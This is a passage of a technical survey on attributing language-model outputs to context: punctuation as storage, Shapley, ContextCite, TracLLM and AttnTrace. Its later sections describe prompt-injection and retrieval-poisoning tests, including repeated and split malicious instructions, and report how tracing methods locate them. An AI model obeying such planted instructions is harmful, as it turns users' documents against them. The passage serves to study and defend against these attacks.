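Full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4, which fits the idea that they hold the facts and rules while other tokens hold the question. At layer 7, keeping only the full stops also gave high accuracy. This is harder to explain, because the causal mask prevents full stops from holding information about a question that comes after them. Unless the prompts also had a full stop after the question, the model was answering accurately without access to the question.

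The question mark alone was sufficient at layer 4, yet accuracy collapsed when Chauhan and colleagues zeroed only the full stops and left every other token intact, including the question mark. They then kept the question mark plus one in fifteen, one in five, half or four-fifths of the other tokens, with the full stops still zeroed, and accuracy fell as they kept more. They attribute this to the other tokens diluting the question mark. The result may also be an artifact of the method, since the model was not trained on mixtures of real activations and zeros.

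Their patching experiment avoids most of these problems. They took two prompts, one beginning with "Dave is nice" and the other with "Ben is purple", and moved the activation at the first full stop from the second prompt into the first. Then they asked the model whether Ben is purple. A yes means the activation at the full stop carried the fact. In DeepSeek, this worked a little over 20% of the time in the first layers, about 60% at layer 4, and about 20% again afterward. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, while the patch had little effect on Gemma.

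They also moved the words of the first sentence without its full stop. In all three models this worked well in early layers and then stopped working, and in GPT-2 and DeepSeek the decline coincided with the peak at the full stop. The timing suggests that the fact moves from the words into the full stop by about layer 4 and elsewhere soon after. The result also shows why a position can store evidence but fail both the necessity and sufficiency tests. At layer 4 of DeepSeek, the full stop held one transferable fact, but the model needs much more than that to answer.

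### Does Gemma store information in punctuation?

Tigges and colleagues found a large punctuation effect in two Gemma models, while Chauhan and colleagues found almost none in another Gemma model. The models may come from different generations, but the experiments differ in more important ways.

The two studies used different tasks, and a model could summarise a clause's sentiment at a comma while leaving the details of a logical rule spread over the words. Tigges and colleagues also used their models without fine-tuning, while Chauhan and colleagues trained all of GPT-2's parameters and fine-tuned the other two models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. That training could have caused some of GPT-2's reliance on punctuation.

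The experiments also differ in how thoroughly they blocked other routes. Chauhan and colleagues patched one layer at a time and let attention adjust. If they overwrite a full stop at layer 4, heads in layer 5 can still attend to the original words or copy information from them into the full stop again. Tigges and colleagues changed the value vectors and froze attention, which makes a contribution from punctuation easier to detect but prevents the model from compensating as it normally might. Chauhan and colleagues cite earlier work on this kind of self-repair as their reason for running a sufficiency test alongside the necessity test.

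The sufficiency test can underestimate how much information punctuation holds. Zeroing everything except punctuation also zeroes the first token, so a model can fail from losing its main sink even if the punctuation holds every fact. The necessity test can overestimate it when a full stop is itself a sink, since zeroing the full stop may damage the model without removing any evidence. A fairer version would keep the sinks and replace the other activations with averages, or with activations from an unrelated prompt.

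Chauhan and colleagues speculate that GPT-2's short context window may encourage early compression, or that Gemma differs because it was trained to imitate a larger model. They can't isolate the cause because the three models differ in size, design and fine-tuning. Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that, on this logic task, no single layer of this Gemma model depends on punctuation in the way that several GPT-2 layers do. Gemma may still store information in punctuation, and the party-story experiment is fairly good evidence that it does.

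### Deleting punctuation from the text

An easier experiment is to delete the punctuation before the model reads the text. Razzhigaev and colleagues did this with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong-4k, a benchmark that hides simple facts among up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. They also deleted stop words (common function words such as "the" and "and"). In a more limited version, they had GPT-4o remove only the stop words and punctuation it classified as safe to delete. The table shows accuracy in percent.

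| Benchmark and model | Original | No punctuation | No stop words | Neither | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 39.1 | 34.7 | 34.2 | 37.7 |
| MMLU, Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 41.1 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| MMLU, Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 41.9 | 36.5 | 35.1 | 40.3 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 34.8 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 34.6 |
| BABILong, Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0 | 37.7 | 33.4 | 32.2 | 38.7 |
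| BABILong, Mistral-7B | 37.3 | 32.2 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 31.2 |
| BABILong, Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 35.9 | 33.1 | 30.7 | 36.0 |
| BABILong, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.6 | 33.3 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 30.8 |

Deleting punctuation lowered scores by 0.7 to 1.4 points on MMLU and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, so the effect is real, though small on MMLU. Razzhigaev and colleagues take these losses as support for the view that models store context in minor tokens, but the losses don't by themselves show that the deleted tokens stored context.

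Deletion can change a text's meaning. Commas separate items in a list, and prepositions like "in" and "on" show location, which could explain why deleting stop words usually does more harm than deleting punctuation. GPT-4o's selection of tokens was supposed to control for this, but it still leaves unusual text that models rarely see in training. Deletion also removes boundaries between sentences and clauses. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, measured how much a model's prediction changes when it has only nearby words to work from, and argue that these boundaries constrain how it combines context. A model might need a full stop to detect where one fact ends, without storing the fact there. If the first full stop was a sink, deleting it also moves the sink.

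The losses don't follow the pattern we would expect if these tokens stored evidence. Determiners were among the tokens that held the most information in the decoding test, yet deleting all the articles lowered scores by at most 3.4 points, and Llama-3-8B's BABILong score rose by 0.1. When GPT-4o was allowed to delete only some of the stop words and punctuation, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost slightly more on BABILong than when everything in both categories was deleted. If the loss measured how much stored evidence was removed, deleting fewer of these tokens should not lower scores more. Noise may explain the difference, or GPT-4o may have made other changes while editing thousands of tokens.

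Deleting a token can also miss information stored there, as with the comma in the restaurant review. For both reasons, it's better to leave the text intact and alter the token's activation. The film-review experiment did this, so odd text or a changed meaning can't explain the 19-point loss from averaging the commas' activations.

### Keeping separators and discarding most other tokens

*SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to save memory. A model generating text normally stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens in its KV cache. SepLLM keeps them only for the first few tokens, the most recent ones, and every separator, such as a comma, full stop or newline. If separators summarise the text before them, the model should lose little information.

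Chen and colleagues first tried this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct without retraining it. The cache figures are for GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

| What the model could attend to | Cache kept | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 77.3 | 65.7 |
| First tokens, latest 256, all separators | 47.4% | 77.2 | 64.7 |
| First tokens, latest 380 | 47.5% | 71.4 | 63.4 |
| First tokens, latest 256, one token in every four | 49.1% | 72.3 | 62.9 |

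The last two rows are the important controls. They use about as much memory on GSM8K, so keeping separators works better there than keeping the same number of recent or evenly spaced tokens. On MMLU the advantage is under two points. The kinds of separator also matter. Keeping four common kinds instead of the default nine gave 76.9 on GSM8K. Keeping only two gave 70.4, although the share of the cache fell only from 37.9% to 36.4%.

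This resembles a keep-only test, but the model also keeps the latest 256 tokens, so the result does not show that separators are sufficient. Keeping only those recent tokens and three initial ones used 26% of the normal cache, so the full texts averaged about 1,000 tokens. Most of that was eight worked examples that came before the problem, so the problem was probably within the recent window much of the time. The separators may therefore have preserved the examples' format and method more than the numbers needed for the answer. They may also help partly by absorbing attention. Averaging their value vectors while keeping their keys would test this.

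Chen and colleagues also hid a sentence in a long text and tested whether the model could retrieve it. SepLLM succeeded in most cases where keeping only the first and latest tokens failed. They conclude that separators held the sentence's information after the cache had dropped its words. However, the Llama-3-8B-Instruct version kept full attention in the first two and last two layers, so the model could still attend to the original words in those layers.

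Models trained with SepLLM's restriction differ because training rewards them for storing information about each segment in its separator. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-160M from scratch so that each position could attend directly only to recent tokens, separators and the first few tokens. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the model scored 29.0% with a window of 64 recent tokens, against 26.7% for a model trained without access to distant separators. With a window of 128, it scored 33.2%, nearly matching the 33.3% of ordinary full attention.

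Existing models can also quickly learn to use separators as summaries. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct matched its full-attention score on GSM8K with less than half the cache. The base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, took 500 steps, which suggests that its separators were less suited to serving as summaries before fine-tuning. We can expect distant evidence to pass through separators in a model trained under this restriction, but in an ordinary model we have to establish that with a patch for the particular task and layer.

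## Removing text when the evidence is repeated, spread thin or needed jointly

Deleting a whole sentence, unlike deleting a comma, also removes anything later tokens could have stored from that sentence. But even if the answer stays the same, the model may have used the sentence in the original run, because other parts of the prompt can support the same answer once the sentence is gone.

### Three ways to score a removal

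Suppose we divide the context into a set N of pieces, and let v(R) be the log-probability of the model's original output when the model is given only the pieces in a subset R. Leave-one-out gives piece i the score v(N) − v(N without i). Some papers use the fall in probability instead, which ranks the pieces in the same order.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, also counts what a piece adds when other pieces are missing. Start with an empty context, add the pieces one at a time in a random order, and note how much v rises when piece i arrives. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

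φᵢ = sum over all sets R without i of [|R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n!] × [v(R plus i) − v(R)]

The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in R come before i. The scores add up to v(N) − v(no pieces), so they divide the context's whole effect among its pieces.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, fit a simple model to random removals instead. In each run they remove every piece with probability one half and record the probability p of the original output. They convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better. After 32 to 256 runs they fit

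log-odds ≈ b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is 1 if the run included piece i and 0 if not. The weights are the scores. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, so it can work with fewer runs than pieces. One example needed only 32 runs for 98 sentences. By a known result on sparse regression, the required number of runs grows in proportion to k log n, where k is the number of pieces that matter.

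The method therefore depends on k being small. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this by counting the sentences whose removal changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more. They found few such sentences for news summaries and for answers to questions about Wikipedia articles. But they removed one sentence at a time, so the count would miss repeated and thinly spread evidence, where k could be large.

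### Choosing what to remove

Scoring single words gives the most detail, but words are hard to remove without disrupting the surrounding text. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied ContextCite to words, it matched or beat the other methods they tried, but word scores predicted the effects of random removals less accurately than sentence scores did. They suggest this is because a statement depends on more words than sentences, and because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

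Removing a sentence can change the meaning of the others. In an example from the ContextCite paper, John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Removing the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John instead.

Removing whole passages keeps most pronouns with the names they refer to, but a passage's score doesn't show which sentence mattered. If one passage states a fact twice, both copies are removed together, so the repetition doesn't hide the fact's effect. When the copies are in different passages, removing one passage can still have little effect because the other copy remains.

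The model's own answer can also repeat the evidence. Suppose it writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." To explain the second sentence, ContextCite keeps the first in place while it removes pieces of the context. The birth year is always available, so the passage it came from may score near zero. Scoring the whole answer at once avoids this, but it mixes the evidence for different statements.

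### Repeated and joint evidence

Take two sentences, with x₁ and x₂ equal to 1 when they are present, and let y be 1 when the model gives its original answer. If the sentences come from different web pages, give the same release date, and either is enough, then y = min(1, x₁ + x₂). *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of joint evidence in which a model reads "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" and concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie. The model needs both sentences, so y = x₁ × x₂.

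| Score | Repeated evidence | Joint evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Each sentence on its own | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Linear fit to random removals | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

With repeated evidence, removing one copy changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both copies a score of zero. The Shapley value gives each 0.5 because the first copy added raises y from 0 to 1, and each copy comes first in half the orders. With joint evidence, the second sentence added gets the credit, so each sentence again gets 0.5. The Shapley value therefore identifies the evidence in both cases but doesn't distinguish repeated evidence from joint evidence.

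The linear fit has the same limitation. The table shows the fit to y itself, without LASSO's penalty or the conversion to log-odds. With both sentences present, this fit predicts 1.25 for repeated evidence and 0.75 for joint evidence, but the true value is 1 in both cases.

The methods diverge as the number of copies grows. With five copies of a fact, leave-one-out still gives each copy zero, and the Shapley value gives each 0.2. The linear fit gives each only 1/16, or 0.0625, because a copy makes a difference only when the other four are absent. If each piece is removed with probability one half, all five copies are removed in one run out of 32 on average, so the answer would fail only about once in a 32-run fit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to break down when many sources contain the same information. They recommend holding back a few random removals from the fit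 to test whether the scores predict their results.

### Thin evidence

Suppose the log-odds of the answer start at −2 and each of 40 sentences adds 0.1. With all 40 present, the log-odds reach 2.

| Context | Log-odds | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 sentences | 2.0 | 0.881 |
| One removed | 1.9 | 0.870 |
| Ten removed | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| All removed | −2.0 | 0.119 |

In leave-one-out, removing a single sentence lowers the probability by 0.011 and the log-probability by 0.012. The 40 log-probability scores add up to about 0.50, a quarter of the 2.00 fall when we remove all the sentences. Running each sentence on its own also shows little effect, raising the probability only from 0.119 to 0.130. The Shapley values add up to the full effect, but each is only 0.019 in probability, which sampling noise can easily hide.

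In principle ContextCite suits this case, because the evidence is additive in log-odds. But a fit to 32 runs can give non-zero weights to at most 32 sentences. If we follow the published algorithm literally, its penalty of 0.01 would also shrink each weight from 0.1 to 0.06, even with unlimited runs. It would set any weight of 0.04 or less to zero, so a hundred sentences that each added 0.04 would all score zero, although together they would move the log-odds by 4. The simplest remedy is to remove larger blocks, since removing ten sentences has a visible effect.

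### Where leave-one-out collapses on real questions

Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, measured how often leave-one-out finds evidence that people had marked. They used 3,279 questions from seven datasets and models that choose from a fixed list of answers in a single pass, without writing any text. They divided each document into sentences, table rows and similar pieces. Besides removing each piece separately, they removed all the marked pieces together, and in another run kept only those pieces. They then put each question into the first category that fitted:

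| What moves the answer | Test |
|---|---|
| One marked piece | Removing it lowers the answer's probability by at least 0.05 |
| Only all marked pieces together | No single removal does this, but removing all of them does |
| Unmarked pieces also hold the evidence | Removing all marked pieces changes the probability by less than 0.05, the marked pieces alone preserve the answer, and removing the whole document changes it |
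| No context needed | Everything else |

Jevidence, their own method, is a probe that predicts leave-one-out scores from attention weights. A method's score in the comparison is how often its top-ranked piece matches a human mark. In the first category, Jevidence led leave-one-out by only 1.2 percentage points on Jeff-1.1-Large, a model fine-tuned for such decisions, and by 4.6 on Gemma-4-31B-it. In the other three, it led by 20 to 30 points on Jeff-1.1-Large and by 34 to 42 on Gemma-4-31B-it. Over all questions on Gemma-4-31B-it, leave-one-out scored 62.9%, ContextCite with 128 runs 79.2%, and Jevidence 88.9%.

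Jevidence isn't always the most accurate. On Qwen3.6-27B, ContextCite scored 81.2%, Jevidence 77.9% and leave-one-out 73.2%. Across 24 models, Jevidence beat leave-one-out on 20.

### How a probe can beat the scores it learned from

For each piece, the probe takes as input each head's attention from the last prompt position to the piece's tokens, plus the average attention from a few positions just before that one. Cheng and colleagues adapted this approach from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They trained the probe on 44,747 other questions, without human marks, by maximising the correlation between its scores and the leave-one-out scores within each question.

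The probe's advantage probably comes from using one set of weights for every question. When a single piece decides the answer, leave-one-out identifies it, and the probe learns which heads attend to such pieces. When a document contains two copies of the evidence, those heads are likely to attend to both, so the probe scores both highly even though their leave-one-out scores are near zero. The probe can't easily learn to predict these low scores because it scores each piece using only the attention paid to that piece, though competition between copies may reduce the attention each receives. The category results fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

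A method can agree with human marks without being faithful to the model. Cheng and colleagues say they want evidence relevant to the question, whether or not it influenced the model. If the model answers correctly without the document, a low leave-one-out score correctly describes what caused the answer, and a high score for the marked sentence is wrong. For repeated evidence, the probe's scores may be closer to what the model used, but human marks can't confirm that.

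Jevidence ranked a marked piece first on 89.9% of the questions Gemma-4-12B-it answered correctly, and still did so on 85.1% of those it answered incorrectly. This helps a reader check the answer, but the marked piece may not have caused the model's error.

In the other experiment, the models judged whether a proposed answer to a financial question was right. Replacing the right answer with a wrong number or the letter x barely affected Jevidence, but leave-one-out then found the marked evidence much less often. Cheng and colleagues interpret Jevidence's stability as robustness. But a model could reject the letter x without doing the calculation, in which case a faithful score for the figures in the report should fall.

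### Searching through groups of texts

TracLLM reduces the number of Shapley calculations by scoring groups of passages before single passages. Suppose the context has 200 passages and we want the five that contributed most. TracLLM first splits the passages into eight groups of 25 and computes a Shapley value for each group. It keeps the best five groups, halves each one, scores the ten new groups, and repeats until every remaining group is a single passage. This takes six rounds and about 58 model runs for each sampled order, compared with 200 runs if the passages were added one by one.

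Wang and colleagues also change the averaging. They point out that "Bob is taller than Charlie" adds a lot when the sentence about Alice is already present and little when it isn't, so an average over all orders dilutes its score. They therefore average only the largest rises, for example the top 20%. They then run the search with several scoring methods and keep each text's highest score. If we take only the largest rise in the two-sentence examples, every sentence scores 1, whether the evidence is repeated or joint. Keeping only the highest values makes evidence harder to miss, but the scores no longer add up to the total effect.

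To test the method, Wang and colleagues inserted the same malicious instruction five times into long documents. In a second test, they added five false texts to a database from which a model retrieved 50 passages. Any one of the five was usually enough to produce the wrong answer. The table gives the share of selected passages that were malicious with Llama-3.1-8B, and the average time per output.

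| Method | Repeated instructions | False texts in retrieval | Seconds, repeated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 0.24–0.34 | 182–464 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.68–0.79 | 0.71–0.82 | 418–1,043 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.72–0.90 | 0.74–0.83 | 362–648 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94–0.98 | 0.75–0.87 | 4–5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 0.78–0.89 | 359–645 |

Leave-one-out fails badly here, as expected from the repeated-evidence example. Running each passage on its own does almost as well as TracLLM in about 1% of the time. This simple method works on these attacks because one malicious passage is usually enough, but it would fail on the sentences about Alice and Bob, which are needed together.

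Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with Shapley values finds all the responsible texts under two conditions. The output must require either all of those texts or at least one of them, and the search must return at least as many texts as there are responsible ones. The first condition fails when the evidence is spread thin, and also when the output requires either copy of a fact that appears twice together with another fact that appears only once.

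### Scoring only unique information

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, take the opposite view of repetition. Their method, RISE, gives a piece credit only for information that the rest of the context doesn't supply. The score for piece Cᵢ starts from the conditional mutual information

I(Cᵢ; T | all other pieces)

where T is the model's output distribution. This measures how much knowing Cᵢ would tell us about the output if we already knew everything else in the context. RISE divides it by the total for all pieces.

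RISE is meant to stop a repeated statement from looking like several independent reasons. Sengupta and colleagues give the example of two people telling a traveller to turn left, where they want the first to get the credit and the second almost none. But by their own theorem, two exact duplicates both score zero, as they do under leave-one-out, because each adds nothing once we know the other. RISE can therefore show that neither copy was individually necessary, but it can't find the source of a repeated fact.

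The experiments are small and give RISE little support. In a test with 30 examples on GPT-2, RISE's two reported results were identical to those of leave-one-out. In another with 20 examples, Sengupta and colleagues measured how much each method split credit between duplicates, where lower is better. RISE scored 0.50, compared with 0.73 for a removal method and 0.29 for attention weights. Mutual information is also an average over many prompts, so it doesn't directly explain a single output.

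### When the model already knows the answer

A fact in the context may also be in the model's weights from training. This is another case of repeated evidence, but we can't remove the copy in the weights. In min(1, x₁ + x₂), let x₁ be the copy in the context and x₂ the copy in the weights. Since x₂ is always 1, removing x₁ never changes the output, so x₁ scores zero under both leave-one-out and the Shapley value.

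Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by fine-tuning three models on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They used four methods, including ContextCite and TracLLM, to rank context passages before and after fine-tuning. Agreement between the two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Scores also fell for the three methods that use the output's probability, but changed only slightly for the fourth, which compares the model's internal activations.

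Trinh and colleagues regard the unstable rankings as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after fine-tuning. That is reasonable if the scores are used to choose citations, but scores meant to show what caused the output should change if the model stops relying on the passage.

They also used the scores to guess whether each passage came from the fine-tuning documents or from a held-out set. No method did much better than chance, and the best reached 52%. They ran this test only on questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any context, so removing either kind of passage may change very little.

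A zero from leave-one-out can therefore have several causes. To separate most of them, we run the model three more times, without passage A, with A alone, and with no context, and compare the results with the original run. Cheng and colleagues use versions of these runs, as do Trinh and colleagues. In the table, 1 means that the model gives its original answer.

| Role of passage A | Full context | Without A | A alone | No context |
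|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only evidence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One of two copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half of joint evidence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Already known to the model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Irrelevant, with evidence elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One of the 40 thin sentences would produce the last pattern, with probabilities of 0.881, 0.870, 0.130 and 0.119. Before calling a passage irrelevant, we should repeat the test with larger groups of passages that include it.

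### Limits on any list of scores

Better sampling can't fully solve the problem, because one number per piece can't describe how pieces interact. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, make this precise. For each subset of features, they compare the true effect of inserting it into an empty input with the sum of its features' scores, and they add up the errors over all subsets. For y = x₁ × x₂, with scores a and b, the total error is

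|a| + |b| + |1 − a − b|

which is never less than 1, whatever scores we choose. For repeated evidence the total is |1 − a| + |1 − b| + |1 − a − b|, and again it can't be less than 1.

You et al. prove a lower bound of this kind for sums of two overlapping products, and calculate that it rises quickly as features are added. These values fit an exponential curve, but they don't prove that the growth is exponential. Part of the rise comes from adding up errors over more subsets, since the number of subsets doubles with each new feature.

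Scoring groups of sentences removes the error. When the evidence is joint, the pair gets a single score of 1, which counts only when both sentences are present. When the evidence is repeated, each sentence gets a score of 1 and the pair gets −1. You et al. prove that a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups, but we still have to find the right groups.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for methods such as the Shapley value, whose scores add up to the total change in the model's output from a baseline. For flexible enough models, these scores can be no better than random guessing at showing how the output responds to a change in one feature. A score of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. The proof is for features that vary continuously, so it doesn't directly cover keeping or removing a sentence,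 but a similar failure can happen there. If y is 1 when exactly one of two sentences is present and 0 otherwise, both sentences have a Shapley value of zero in the full context, although removing either one changes y from 0 to 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then querying the model directly. For a repeated fact, that means removing every copy.

### Cost and assumptions

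| Method | Model runs for n pieces | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n | Each important piece is necessary by itself |
| Each piece on its own | n short runs | One piece is enough |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | An average over all contexts answers the question |
| Sampled Shapley values | About n per order | As above, with enough orders |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | Few pieces matter, and their effects add up in log-odds |
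| TracLLM | Grows with log n | Few pieces matter, and their groups stand out early |
| Jevidence | None after training | Attention patterns carry over to new questions |

RISE is not in the table because its cost depends on how we estimate the mutual information.

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are practical only for a few documents. It also warns against assuming that documents are independent, because those retrieved for the same query tend to overlap. *MaxShapley* (2025) makes the exact calculation efficient by having a language model rate how well each source supports each point in an answer. The scores divide credit for support, so they don't show which source influenced the model that wrote the answer.

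*AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out by scoring groups of text before their parts. It can also replace the model under study with a smaller one, but smaller substitutes give less faithful scores. Such approximations can miss repeated evidence, as leave-one-out itself does.

Jevidence is by far the fastest method at the time of use. On the Gemma-based models it added 2% to 7% to the time of an ordinary run, while leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long as Jevidence and ContextCite with 128 runs took 68 to 88 times as long. However, Jevidence first requires a lot of computation for training. The training documents had about eight pieces each, so computing leave-one-out scores for 44,747 questions takes roughly 400,000 model runs, and Cheng and colleagues train a separate probe for each model.

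## Using attention weights to locate the evidence

Removal methods need many extra model runs. Looking for the evidence in the attention weights takes less compute, because the model already calculated them when it produced the answer.

The simplest method scores a passage by averaging A(i) over its tokens, where A(i) is the attention that context token i receives from the output tokens, averaged over output tokens, heads and layers. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) uses this method as a baseline and gives two reasons it fails. First, only a few tokens in a decisive passage receive much attention, and these are often delimiters such as full stops. Second, when several passages could each have produced the output, they share the available attention, which the paper calls dispersion.

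### How averaging loses the evidence

Suppose a decisive passage has 100 tokens, of which five receive an attention weight of 0.02 each and the other 95 receive 0.0002 each. The average weight is about 0.0012. An irrelevant passage whose tokens each receive 0.001 has a similar average, even though five tokens in the decisive passage each receive twenty times as much attention as any token in the irrelevant one.

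Dispersion comes from softmax, which divides each token's exp(s), where s is its attention score, by the total over all tokens. As an example, exp(s) could be 1 for each of 100 ordinary tokens, 100 for each evidence token and 800 for an attention sink.

| Tokens competing with the 100 ordinary ones | Calculation | Attention on each evidence token |
|---|---|---|
| One evidence token | 100 / 200 | 0.50 |
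| Five evidence tokens | 100 / 600 | 0.17 |
| One evidence token and the sink | 100 / 1,000 | 0.10 |
| Five evidence tokens and the sink | 100 / 1,400 | 0.07 |

With five evidence tokens and no sink, total attention to the evidence rises from 0.50 to 0.83, but each token receives only a third as much as the single evidence token did before.

Within this one head, the ranking doesn't change, because an evidence token gets 100 times as much attention as an ordinary one in every row. Averaging over heads is a problem because most heads may have little to do with the answer. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that in Mistral-7B, sinks took 60% of all attention in windows of 2,048 tokens, and a third of the 1,024 heads accounted for half of the remaining attention. Heavy attention doesn't show that a head matters, either. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis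 via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) found that the average attention a head pays to a relation between tokens does not necessarily relate to the model's performance.

Suppose only 10 of 1,024 heads follow the evidence. If each gives an evidence token a weight of 0.50, together they add 0.0049 to that token's average weight across all heads. If dispersion reduces each weight to 0.17, they add only 0.0017, and an irrelevant token that gains 0.002 from the other heads would then rank above the evidence.

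### AttnTrace: top tokens and random subsets

AttnTrace changes plain averaging in two ways. First, it averages attention over only the K most attended tokens in each passage, with K = 5 by default. In the example above, the decisive passage then scores 0.02 and the irrelevant one 0.001.

Second, it repeats the calculation on random subsets of the context. It draws 40% of the passages, appends the original output without generating a new one, and scores the passages in that subset. It then averages the results over 30 subsets. Suppose the context has five evidence tokens and 100 ordinary ones. A subset containing one evidence token will typically contain one or two of the other four and about 40 ordinary tokens. That token's attention rises from 0.17 to 100/240 = 0.42 with one other evidence token, or to 100/340 = 0.29 with two.

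The published formula adds up a passage's scores and divides by 30, however many subsets the passage was in. A passage is in 12 subsets on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so its final score depends partly on how many subsets happened to include it. Dividing by the number of subsets that contained it would remove this source of noise.

Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on dispersion. Suppose m tokens can each induce the output. Let q be the query vector, d its dimension, and λ the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the tokens' keys, which is small when the keys are similar. The largest attention weight on any of these tokens is at most

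1 / [1 + (m − 1) exp(−‖q‖ √(2mλ/d))]

If the keys are identical, λ is zero and the bound is 1/m, so five such tokens can't each receive an attention weight above 0.20. The bound weakens quickly once the keys differ. If ‖q‖√(λ/d) equals 1, the bound is 0.86 for five tokens and 0.91 for ten, which allows one token to take nearly all the attention. The theorem therefore explains dispersion among near-copies better than among different pieces of evidence.

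In one of the paper's examples, ten similar planted documents supported the same false answer, and the keys of their final tokens formed a cluster. Across the dataset, the highest attention weight on any planted token fell as the number of planted documents grew, with the context length held fixed.

The ablations support both changes. K worked best between 5 and 10. When each subset held 10% of the texts and the context contained five malicious ones, K = 5 improved precision by 10% and recall by 7% over averaging whole passages. Accuracy rose and then fell as the subsets grew towards the full context, and it levelled off as the number of subsets increased.

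The main tests reuse the two attacks from the TracLLM experiments. The attacker plants five copies of an instruction in one attack and five false texts in the other. Each method selects five texts. Precision is the share of selected texts that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious texts that the method selects. The table shows precision with Llama-3.1-8B. HotpotQA is a set of questions that each require information from two passages.

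| Method | Repeated instructions | False texts, HotpotQA | False texts, two other datasets | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.72–0.81 | 0.75 | 0.84–0.87 | 1–3 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 0.80 | 0.78–0.89 | 96–645 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89–0.96 | 6–44 |

On HotpotQA, recall was also 0.95 for AttnTrace and 0.80 for TracLLM. TracLLM was already close to perfect on repeated instructions, and the two methods performed about equally with Qwen-2-7B.

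Removing the selected texts tests more directly whether they caused the output. In one experiment with three false texts per question, the attack success rate was 49% before removal, 4% after removal, and 6% with no attack.

AttnTrace can also find joint evidence. When an attacker split an instruction into four pieces, its precision was 0.78 to 0.84 and its recall was 0.77 to 0.87. RAGOrigin, which scores each retrieved text independently, had a precision of about 0.33. But when each malicious text worked alone, RAGOrigin matched or beat AttnTrace, and it took a third to two-thirds as long.

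The result for split instructions is surprising because only about 2.6% of random subsets contain all four pieces, so attention must often pick out a piece without the others. This is probably possible because AttnTrace supplies the output, so a head that matches similar text can find a piece that could not have produced the output alone. For the same reason, a passage that merely resembles the output might score highly without having caused it.

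Similar caution applies when researchers use Llama's attention to explain another model. Wang and colleagues traced GPT-5's outputs this way and found 92% of the malicious texts. The method is useful for investigating an attack, but it doesn't show how GPT-5 itself used the context.

### Learning which heads to trust

AttnTrace gives every head the same weight. AT2, the method introduced in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learns a separate weight θ for each head. With H heads in the whole model, a passage s scores

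θ₁A₁(s) + θ₂A₂(s) + … + θ_H A_H(s)

where A₁(s) is the first head's attention from the output to the passage, summed over the passage's tokens and averaged over the output tokens.

To learn the weights, Cohen-Wang and colleagues take 2,000 examples and mask a random half of the context tokens in each, repeating this 32 times per example. They choose the weights that make the scores correlate best with the log-odds of the original output. This takes about 64,000 model runs but is done only once per model. Afterwards, scoring a new output takes less than half the time of an ordinary run, even if the attention weights have to be computed again.

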